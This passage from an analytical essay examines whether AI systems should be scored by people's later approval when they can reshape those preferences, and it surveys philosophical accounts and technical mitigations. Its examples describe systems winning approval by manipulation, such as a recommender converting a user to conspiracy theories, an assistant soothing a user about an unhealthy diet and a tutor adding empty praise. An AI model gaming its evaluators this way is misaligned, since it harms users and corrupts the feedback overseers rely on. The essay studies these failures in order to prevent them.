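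The reasoning "I'll be glad I did it" therefore supports both choices. Harman argues that having a child now would still be unreasonable, however glad of it the girl would later be, because her life will go so much better if she waits.

Harman traces the mistake to a principle she calls Reflection for Desires. Under this principle, if you reasonably expect to have a reasonable preference later, and you don't expect to be in a worse position then to know the facts or judge their value, you should have that preference now. A similar principle for beliefs is more plausible, because the truth stays the same and you can treat your better-informed later self as an expert on it. But what it is reasonable to prefer depends partly on whom you love. The mother's love for her child makes it reasonable for her to prefer that he exists, but the fourteen-year-old doesn't yet have a child to love.

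Harman still thinks that expected gladness is usually good evidence. If she works on a paper tonight instead of going to a film, she will be glad tomorrow because working was the better choice. Gladness is not good evidence when it comes from something else, such as misleading information, love for someone or an inability to identify with the person one would otherwise have become. Harman therefore distrusts the argument that a person should join the army reserves because they will be glad they did. Service would make them tougher and more respectful of authority, but it would also teach them to value these traits.

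The strength of someone's later approval is no better a guide. Harman imagines Mary, who has four children and can barely make ends meet. A fifth child would leave her and her other children considerably worse off. If she decides against having one, she will be mildly glad she was prudent, but if she has the child, she will find it unbearable to imagine life without him. Scoring Mary's choices by how strongly she approves afterwards would favour having the child, the choice she knows to be unwise.

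Harman's most disputed example is about parents who decide against a cochlear implant, a device that gives some hearing, for their deaf baby. His deafness will shape his character and friendships, and his parents will love the person he becomes and reasonably be glad of their decision. Harman still thinks they should choose the implant, because she considers it worse to be deaf than to hear. Howard doesn't share this view, and many deaf people reject it. Harman doesn't need the view to argue against Reflection for Desires, because the fourteen-year-old mother is also a counterexample. But she does need it for her stronger claim that people can reasonably prefer an outcome that is worse in every way they should care about. The fourteen-year-old's case doesn't support that claim, because her choice was at least better for her son, who wouldn't otherwise exist.

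In *The View from Here* (2013), R. Jay Wallace extends the problem from single choices to the conditions that made a person's life possible. He argues that if she affirms the things she is most attached to, she is also committed to affirming whatever had to happen for them to exist, which can include past injustices that no one should be glad of. In *La Révolution est un bloc?*, a paper on Wallace's view, Lenman gives the example of the two world wars. It would have been better if they had never happened. But they changed where enormous numbers of young people were living and whom they met, so many people alive today would not exist without them, and it is hard for those people to wish the wars away. That difficulty doesn't justify the wars, so affirming one's life can't be enough to justify what led to it.

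### Asking about the alternative as well

Howard's solution is to predict how the person would feel about each available choice. If I would be glad to have worked on my paper and would regret having gone to the film, I have a reason to work. If a deaf child would be glad of an implant and equally glad to have grown up without one, his parents have to decide on grounds other than his later attitude.

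Howard retells a story about an old clown of the Fratellini family whose father broke his legs in childhood so that he would walk comically. The clown blessed his father for it. Howard explains what is wrong with his approval using Jon Elster's idea of adaptive preferences, which people form unconsciously in response to having fewer options. Elster's book *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable in which a fox that can't reach some grapes decides they are sour.

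The clown's father breaks the boy's legs to narrow his options, so he can't know beforehand whether his son's approval will reflect a love of clowning or an effort to cope. If he leaves the boy's legs alone, his son will also be glad, and the father will have no such reason to doubt that approval. Howard concludes that the son's later attitudes could justify leaving his legs alone but not breaking them. Her argument doesn't depend on clowning being a bad life, which the father would dispute.

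This argument would apply to an AI system that won approval by making decisions harder to reverse. But Elster's account gives no reason to distrust Alice's approval, because her assistant changed how much she minds her diet without taking any option away, and she can still buy vegetables whenever she likes.

### The case for the later judge

There is also a good argument for trusting the later judgment. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), Mill proposed judging which of two pleasures is better by asking people who know both. If nearly all of them prefer one, and not because they feel morally obliged to, that one is more valuable. Someone who has never learned to follow a string quartet can't say whether learning is worth the trouble, but a musician can, because she remembers not understanding the music. On this view, her approval of her lessons counts for more than her earlier complaints about them.

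Mill required nearly everyone who knows both pleasures to agree, so a single satisfied user isn't enough. His judges must also still be able to enjoy both. Mill admitted that some people give up the higher pleasures for the lower, but said they had first lost their capacity for the higher ones. That may well be true, but it lets anyone who has already decided which pleasure is higher dismiss the judges who disagree. Influenced Bob has lived both with and without conspiracy theories. We could say that he has lost the ability to appreciate ordinary news, but he could reply that his old self never had the ability to see what was going on.

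L. A. Paul, in *Transformative Experience* (2014), doubts that a person can decide whether to undergo a life-changing experience by relying on reports from people who have had it and approve of it. She imagines a choice about whether to become a vampire. Everyone who has become one recommends it and says that no human can understand what it is like. They may have discovered something wonderful, or becoming vampires may have made them like being vampires. A human can't find out which by imagining it, and by the time she can judge from experience, she will have a vampire's preferences. Paul thinks having a child presents the same problem, since it can change both what parents know and what they care about.

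This is also a problem for public policy. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who made the case for "nudges" that steer people without forbidding anything, said that a nudge should make people better off "as judged by themselves". In the 2019 paper "As Judged by Themselves", Paul and Sunstein point out that this standard may not identify a single best option when the nudge also changes the people judging it. If people would endorse whichever option the government steered them towards, the government can't use their endorsement to decide which one to choose.

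Krister Bykvist takes the later self's side more firmly. In *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006), he argues that someone deciding what would be best for herself should ignore how she would feel about a life if she never led it. To assess a marriage, she should consider how she would feel about it as a married person, not as the single person she would otherwise be. The outcome term calculated for Bob instead relies on what an uninfluenced Bob would think of a life with conspiracy theories, which on Bykvist's view is irrelevant to what would be prudent for Bob. But Bykvist is discussing people who make choices for themselves. His view gives much less support to a company that wants to choose for Bob, because even if his new life suits him, Bob can complain that nobody had the right to change him.

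Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), proposes a compromise in which a person averages the values of her past, present and future selves and gives each a weight. In Bob's case, suppose that initial Bob has weight w and final Bob has the rest. Constant influence then scores

w × (−300) + (1 − w) × 300 = 300 − 600w,

while constant inaction scores 30 at any weight, because Bob stays the same. Influence wins if initial Bob's weight is below 0.45, and inaction wins if it is above. A developer who uses this method still has to choose the weight.

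### Two stories with the same numbers

A rule that works for Bob should also work for other people. Carroll and colleagues test this with the example of Diana, who is tired and scrolling through bad news on her couch. Her AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which leaves her energized, or do nothing, which leaves her tired. When she is tired, she doesn't want nudges. Once she is energized, she does want them, including for times when she is tired, even though she knows she would object then.

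Diana's case is mathematically identical to Bob's. Tired Diana gives the same scores as unaffected Bob, energized Diana gives the same scores as influenced Bob, and a nudge has the same effect on her as a conspiracy theory has on him. Yet many people would trust energized Diana's judgment but not influenced Bob's. They might say she speaks for her "higher self", while he has been misled by the conspiracy theory.

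Suppose the system should nudge Diana and leave Bob alone. Carroll and colleagues argue that no general rule based only on the mathematical description can then give the right answer in both cases, because the numbers are the same and the rule must return the same result. Scoring by final preferences favours influencing both people at every step, and scoring by initial preferences favours leaving both alone. With Pettigrew's weights, a system that gives initial preferences a weight below 0.45 will nudge Diana, but it will also convert Bob.

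Howard's comparison fails for the same reason. Bob would be glad of the outcome whether or not the system influenced him, and so would Diana. Mill's appeal to judges who have experienced both alternatives doesn't help either, since Bob after being influenced and Diana after being energized would both qualify.

Someone could avoid the argument by denying that the system should nudge Diana. She may have good reasons to want to be left alone, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that nudging her could be paternalistic. Scoring by initial preferences would then handle both cases correctly. But to be consistent, they would also have to forbid a trainer from giving a single unwanted reminder to someone who would be grateful for it within minutes.

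A more promising reply is that the description leaves out something important, such as how the change came about. Perhaps Diana hired the trainer to push her when she was tired, while Bob only wanted to read the news. Perhaps the trainer sends honest reminders, while the feed shows made-up stories. If people considered all of this when giving the scores, the two cases might no longer look the same. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument depends partly on an incomplete description. But they doubt that developers could collect everything relevant and turn it into scores, and they think the scores could still match even if developers did.

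Describing the process more fully would help. If the trainer had got Diana moving by making her ashamed of her body, many people would trust energized Diana less, although her scores could be the same. But people also judge where the change led. Suppose both systems use the same polite reminders, one to exercise and the other to read about a secret world government. Most people would still trust energized Diana more than influenced Bob, because exercise does most people good and the secret government doesn't exist.

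A developer could add both kinds of information to the description, but would then have to decide how much a false claim, a request made in advance or an improvement in someone's health should count. These are moral judgments, and the scores were supposed to make them unnecessary. Asking users afterwards which influences they consider legitimate wouldn't avoid these judgments, because a system that can change Bob's view of conspiracy theories may also be able to change his view of how it persuaded him.

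## Using later judgment without rewarding the production of approval

A system gains from changing the person who judges it only if her changed judgment affects its score. Developers can weaken that effect in several ways, but each loses some of the benefit of using later judgment.

### Asking people the system hasn't influenced

The most direct way to avoid rewarding a system for producing approval is to have someone else judge the results. The developer of Alice's assistant could show her original request, her meals and her blood tests to people who have never used the assistant. If a similar panel judged Bob's case and gave the scores Bob gives when he is unaffected, the system would get −300 instead of 300 for constant influence, and would do best by leaving him alone. Using outside judges keeps the outcome term described earlier and drops the evaluator term.

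The panel should probably not read the assistant's messages, because the soothing language might win them over too. But without the messages, they can't tell whether the assistant was honest with her.

The judges also need standards close to those Alice would have had. A stranger who has never cared about his health is a poor guide to what she wanted, even if the assistant hasn't influenced him. Carroll and colleagues sketch a way to learn how a person in a given cognitive state would judge, by collecting feedback from people already in that state. This works only if different people can share a state, at least in how they evaluate things, and if the developer can tell which state each person is in.

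Such judges may also lack the experience that Mill thought a good judge needs. A developer assessing an AI music teacher could ask people who learned to enjoy difficult music from a human teacher. They know what the lessons lead to, and the AI had no part in forming their taste.

### Estimating the preferences a person would have had

Developers can also try to predict how the person herself would have judged without the system's influence. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) scored a recommender by the preferences its users would have developed if they had seen random items. They treat showing random items as a rough substitute for having no recommender.

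They first train a model on users' past choices to predict how preferences change. They then run the model forward twice, once with random items and once with the new recommender, and calculate

score = Σ E[ x_t · u_t^random ], summed over time.

Here x_t describes the item that the user picks from the new recommender at time t, and u_t^random is the preferences she would have had by then if she had been shown random items. The product is high when the item suits those preferences. Making her like an item therefore doesn't raise the product unless she would have liked it anyway.

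The researchers tested this on simulated users whose choices were more predictable under some preferences than others, so a recommender could raise engagement by changing what users liked. They trained one recommender on long-term engagement alone and another on an equal mix of engagement, the score under users' initial preferences, and the score under their counterfactual preferences.

| Preferences used for scoring | Trained on engagement alone | Trained on the mix |
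|---|---|---|
| Those users had at the time (engagement) | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Those they had at the start | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Those they would have had with random items | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The second recommender did better on the last two rows partly because it was trained on them. It also lost about 30% of the engagement, which few companies would accept willingly.

These scores come from the rules governing the simulated users, and nobody knows the equivalent rules for real users. A learned model scored the engagement-trained recommender at 2.05 by counterfactual preferences, although the true figure was −1.09. The model still ranked the two recommenders correctly, but a developer who had only the engagement-trained one would have concluded that it served people fairly well. The method also needs an assumption about how preferences lead to choices, because nobody observes preferences directly.

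Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, generalize the idea. When calculating the reward for an action, the developer replaces the person's preferences with those that some default behaviour would have led to, so the system can't gain by changing the person's actual preferences. The developer has to choose the default, as in the repair that makes a learning process uninfluenceable. They can simulate a default policy, assume a rule for how preferences usually drift, or freeze preferences as they are now.

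One of their examples shows what this does and doesn't prevent. An agent is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and takes the short path. An agent that calculates its reward as if the person will stay put gains nothing by pushing, so it takes the long path. But if the person falls in by accident, this agent takes the short path. Similarly, a recommender that had accidentally converted Bob would have no incentive to stop serving the converted Bob.

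Such accidents may be common. In a simulation where people grow more interested in whatever they see, the method slowed the drift in users' preferences with little loss of accuracy, but didn't stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift, so they are a doubtful substitute for having no recommender. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that removing the incentive makes a system safe only if its unintended effects are unlikely to do harm. How to prove that is, in their view, an open problem. They add that, beyond a single step, experiments alone can't identify the effects their method needs, so developers must rely on simulations or further assumptions.

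Even a perfect estimate of what people would prefer if nobody influenced them can be a poor guide, because they may not have experienced what they want. A man may long to be a poet without anyone's influence, yet dislike the life once he has it. A system scored by such counterfactual preferences would still push him into it. It would also give more clickbait to users who have never grown tired of it.

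### Pausing before asking

Some influence wears off. Bob returns to normal after one step without conspiracy theories, so a developer could make the system do nothing at the last step before asking for his judgment. Of the four sequences of actions that remain possible, never influencing him scores highest, at 30. The others score −80, −80 and −190.

This depends on how reliably the effect fades. Suppose that Bob stays converted through the pause with probability p. Influencing him at both of the first two steps then scores, on average,

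100p − 190(1 − p),

which is more than the 30 points for leaving him alone if p is above about 0.76. A pause does nothing about Alice if she has stopped minding her diet for good. It doesn't help the poet either, because the best policy under his final preferences already ended with a pause, which brought back his longing.

How long people should go without the system before judging it depends on what should fade in that time. A mood may pass overnight and a habit may take weeks, while a false belief may last until somebody corrects it. During a longer pause, people forget more of what happened, and some can't be reached again. Those who rely on the system also have to do without it for longer, which could be dangerous if it is helping someone through a depression.

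### Keeping a comparison group

A developer can give a system to a random half of the people who want it and follow both halves, much as researchers did when they paid people to deactivate Facebook. The developer can then learn about life without the system from people who went without it, rather than from users' guesses.

If both groups rate their own lives, changed standards can still distort the comparison. Suppose that users of a wellness assistant rate their past six months at 7.0 out of 10, and people without it rate theirs at 6.0. The developer then asks people without the assistant to rate anonymous accounts of the users' six months, and their ratings average 5.8. Judged by people whose standards the assistant hasn't changed, its users did slightly worse. The 1.0-point gap is the sum of an outcome term of −0.2 (5.8 − 6.0) and an evaluator term of 1.2 (7.0 − 5.8). This calculation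 depends on how well the accounts describe the users' lives, and a few pages may leave out much of what made those months good or bad.

A comparison group doesn't make later approval any safer as a training target. A developer might reward the system for its users' average rating minus the comparison group's. But the system can't affect the comparison group, so the subtraction lowers every policy's score by the same amount and doesn't change their ranking. The policy of constantly influencing Bob would score 270 instead of 300 and would still rank first.

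The group without the system may also use a competitor's product or be affected by friends who use this one. That group could also be given an alternative rather than nothing. Kanwal and Tran suggest that the right comparison for an educational system may be a human tutor, who changes students too.

### Requiring every version of the person to agree

In the paper about Alice and Bob, Carroll and colleagues propose a rule that doesn't choose between earlier and later selves. If EU_θ(π) is the expected total score that the person would give a policy π when in state θ, then π is acceptable only if

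EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every state θ she could reach.

The system picks an acceptable policy where switching to any other acceptable policy couldn't make one version of her better off without making another worse off.

If the system influences Bob at k of the three steps, unaffected Bob gives it

10(3 − k) − 100k = 30 − 110k.

He gives inaction 30, so he rejects even one step of influence. Influenced Bob gives −300 + 200k and would like as much influence as possible, but one objection is enough to rule out an option, so only inaction passes.

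Accurate shopping advice is different. Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution but, without advice, would buy one that lacks it, for a utility of −1. An honest adviser directs her to the cheapest suitable model, for a utility of 1. She wants 8K both before and after the conversation, so the earlier and later versions of her both prefer the advice. The developer still has to ask each version to judge what actually happened, because before the conversation she thought the other television was suitable and might have rejected the advice.

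The rule's main drawback is that it often rules out every action. Kanwal and Tran object that inaction always passes, so a cautious developer would end up with a system that seldom acts. Carroll and colleagues accept that the rule is conservative, and suggest that if no action passes, developers should reconsider whether to build the system.

It also strongly favors whatever counts as inaction. Suppose Bob's existing feed shows him conspiracy theories at every step, and the developer treats leaving the feed alone as inaction. Influenced Bob gives the existing feed 300 points and any change fewer, so he can block every improvement.

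Agreement also doesn't guarantee that the person will feel better. The man who drinks too little water first scores his situation −1. If the system makes him anxious about dehydration, he drinks as much as he originally wanted but scores his new situation −5. Under Carroll and colleagues' rule, the system still makes him anxious, because once anxious he would score drinking less even lower. Both before and after the change, his scores compare only the two amounts of water and leave out the harm of becoming anxious.

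### Treating endorsement as a limit

Another approach is to require a certain amount of later approval without rewarding any more than that. In Kanwal and Tran's proposal, the system pursues its best estimate of the person's well-being, but only in ways that keep

D(τ; θ_T) < ε.

Here τ is everything that happened up to time T, θ_T is the person's preferences at that time, and D measures how dissatisfied she is when she looks back. D is high if she would have preferred some readily available alternative. The tolerance ε is how much dissatisfaction the developer will accept.

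Suppose an AI tutor can offer one of three courses. A demanding course raises later exam results by 10 points, and 55% of students approve of it afterwards. The same course with some empty praise added raises results by 9.5 points, and 62% approve. An easy course raises results by 4 points, and 80% approve. A tutor rewarded for approval will choose the easy course. A tutor rewarded for exam results, with a minimum of 50% approval, will choose the demanding course without the praise. But if the minimum is 60%, it will add the praise. A minimum therefore still gives the tutor a reason to seek approval when good teaching alone falls just short of it.

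The limit also uses the judgment of the person as she is at the end. Influenced Bob has no complaint about constant influence, so it passes however low the tolerance. Kanwal and Tran therefore add other limits. One forbids the system from increasing factual errors in the beliefs behind someone's preferences. Another restricts how far and how fast preferences may move away from a baseline policy π₀. At each time t it measures

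Δ(t) = d( E_π[θ_t], E_π₀[θ_t] ),

where d is some measure of distance, and it caps both each Δ(t) and their sum. Because the formula compares averages, it can miss large changes. A system with an equal chance of pushing someone to either political extreme would leave her expected position in the middle, and would count as having no influence.

Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that much of their proposal remains undefined. They don't settle how to measure dissatisfaction, which parts of the past count as open to revision, or how to combine a person's passing wants with her lasting values. Developers would also have to choose the tolerance, the baseline and the date. The date alone could decide Alice's case if she is content after a year and ill after ten.

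### Using later judgments only for audits and vetoes

Developers can train a system on other signals and use later judgments only to check the result. They might follow up a random sample of users after three months, investigate the objections and withhold a version that draws too many. Training then never directly rewards approval. The check also relies on objections, which are often better evidence than approval when a treatment tends to win people over.

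The protection weakens each time a developer revises a rejected version and tries again. Suppose that a harmful version has a 20% chance of passing the audit because it has won over enough of its users. If the developer makes ten slightly different versions, each equally harmful and with its own 20% chance, the probability that at least one passes is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%.

Repeated attempts at the audit have selected for passing it, even though nobody has trained on it. A developer can reduce this effect by limiting the number of attempts and asking new people different questions each time. Having someone outside the company run the audit would also help, since a team facing a launch date has good reason to keep trying new versions until one passes.

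An audit also gives a developer much less information than training on every rating would. The developer may learn that people regret the advice they got about their jobs, but not which replies to change. An audit also takes at least as long as the follow-up, so the developer must either delay the release by three months or let the first users bear the risk.

### What a person would endorse on reflection

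Some developers appeal to a judgment that nobody gives. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude, people's reliance on the model is acceptable if they would endorse it on reflection. For instance, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it. In its August 2025 post on what it optimizes ChatGPT for, OpenAI described a test closer to asking an outside judge, which was whether its staff would feel reassured if someone they loved turned to ChatGPT for support.

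Endorsement on reflection differs from later approval because it is hypothetical. Alice's assistant can cause her to say "yes" next year, and anyone can record her answer, but that doesn't show that she would endorse the assistant's behaviour if she thought about it calmly, with all the facts. A system that aims at the hypothetical judgment therefore has less reason to get her to say "yes".

But somebody has to estimate the hypothetical judgment. If developers estimate it from users' later ratings, they bring back the incentive they wanted to avoid. If the model estimates it, the estimate may just reflect the model's existing assumptions about what is good for the user. The answer could also depend on where the reflection starts. Alice might reach a different conclusion if she reflected carefully before the soothing than if she did so after it.

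A person may never reach the ideal state in which she would judge well. Carroll and colleagues consider adding that ideal self to the versions of her who must all agree, which can only make their rule stricter because it adds one more possible objection. Letting the ideal self decide alone would make the rule less strict, but the developer would first have to say what that self values. Serving those values could even lead the actual person away from them, as serving the would-be poet's ambition makes him a man who dislikes poetry.

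### Conditions under which later judgment helps

Later judgment is most useful when people can observe the outcome, the system can't influence their standards, their answers depend little on memory, and the people who answer resemble those who don't. It also helps if the developer optimizes the system only lightly for those answers. The table applies these conditions to three products.

| Condition | Shopping adviser | Tutor | Companion chatbot |
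|---|---|---|---|
| Observable outcomes | Good for the product bought, poor for those rejected | Good for skills that later tests measure | Poor, since friendships and loneliness have many causes |
| Standards out of the system's reach | Mostly, if the customer states her needs first | Not for the student's interests, but yes for exams that others set | No, because it can change what people expect of a listener |
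| Reliable memory | Hardly needed, as she can inspect the product | Doubtful for effort, not needed for test results | Doubtful after months of conversations |
| Representative respondents | Returns cover all buyers, but not people who bought nothing | Good if the school also tests students who stopped using it | Poor, since disappointed users leave and attached ones stay |
| Limited optimization pressure | Possible, if the developer also checks that returns stay easy | Possible, if results from later courses serve only as an audit | Difficult, if the company's income depends on users returning |

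The shopping adviser is the best candidate for training on hindsight feedback, as in RLHS. The developer should also check a sample of the options that customers rejected.

An AI tutor is supposed to change its students, so requiring them to approve of the changes beforehand would rule out some good teaching. Scores on exams written by someone else are a safer target than students' opinions, though the tutor could still neglect whatever the exams leave out. Surveying former students a few years later, and comparing their answers with those of similar students who had a human tutor, could reveal some of that neglect.

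The companion meets the fewest conditions, and its developer would do better not to train on approval at all. The developer could randomly delay access for some applicants to see how people fare without it, and friends or relatives could report changes that users don't notice. If many users object to the companion after a month away from it, the developer has a strong reason to withhold the next version. If they ask for it back, it may be because they found it valuable or because they have lost touch with the people they used to talk to.
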